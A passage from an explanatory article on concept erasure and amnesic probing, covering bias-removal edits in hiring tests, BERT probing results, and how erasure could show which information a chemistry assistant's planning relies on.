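Karvonen and Marks used a related edit on much larger models, and their hiring experiments are the clearest practical success. The edit reduced bias even when the only clue to an applicant's race was the name of a college. It lowered MMLU scores by less than 0.5% in Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% in Gemma 3. Setting the value along the attribute's direction to zero instead of the midpoint could leave Gemma 3 unable to give a valid answer. The edit succeeded because the models stopped relying on race and gender but could still assess a CV, which was the capability the developers wanted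 to keep.

None of these experiments tested the removal of a multi-step skill from a large language model, so they don't answer the main question about planning.

### Finding out which information a skill uses

Erasure does provide one kind of evidence about capabilities. If a skill gets worse when a property is erased from the activations, the model was probably using that property. A probe alone cannot show this, because a model may encode a property it never uses. Elazar and colleagues call the method amnesic probing, and their results on BERT show how much its results can differ from those of ordinary probing. In this test, BERT was given each word as input and named it correctly about 94% of the time before any edit.

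| Property | Accuracy of a linear probe | Most common label | BERT after removing random directions | BERT after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

A probe could easily read where phrases begin, but removing this information from the last layer did no harm. Removing the basic part of speech did a lot of harm, much more than removing the same number of random directions. To check whether losing these labels caused the harm, Elazar and colleagues gave them back to BERT as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3%. For the grammatical relations between words, the same check brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so INLP must have destroyed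 other information too when it removed 738 directions.

Later studies have kept these controls. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses a simplified version of LEACE to find which features of brain recordings a model relies on. A feature counts only if erasing it lowers the model's score reliably and by more than erasing random directions does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that the method assumes that a probe can read the property and that the eraser removes it without damaging anything else.

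A negative result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found one attention head that encoded a galaxy's spatial extent better than any other, and disabling it had a negligible effect on redshift prediction. The model did use spatial extent, but the information was spread over several heads. Replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered the *R*² for redshift from 0.931 to 0.556, below the 0.869 the model achieves with no image.

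A safety team could study its chemistry assistant in the same way. It could erase one structural property of molecules at a time, such as the presence of an ester group, and compare the effect on planning with the effect on naming compounds and with the effect of random erasure. If planning got much worse and naming did not, the team would have found information that planning particularly depends on, and would know where to look in the weights.
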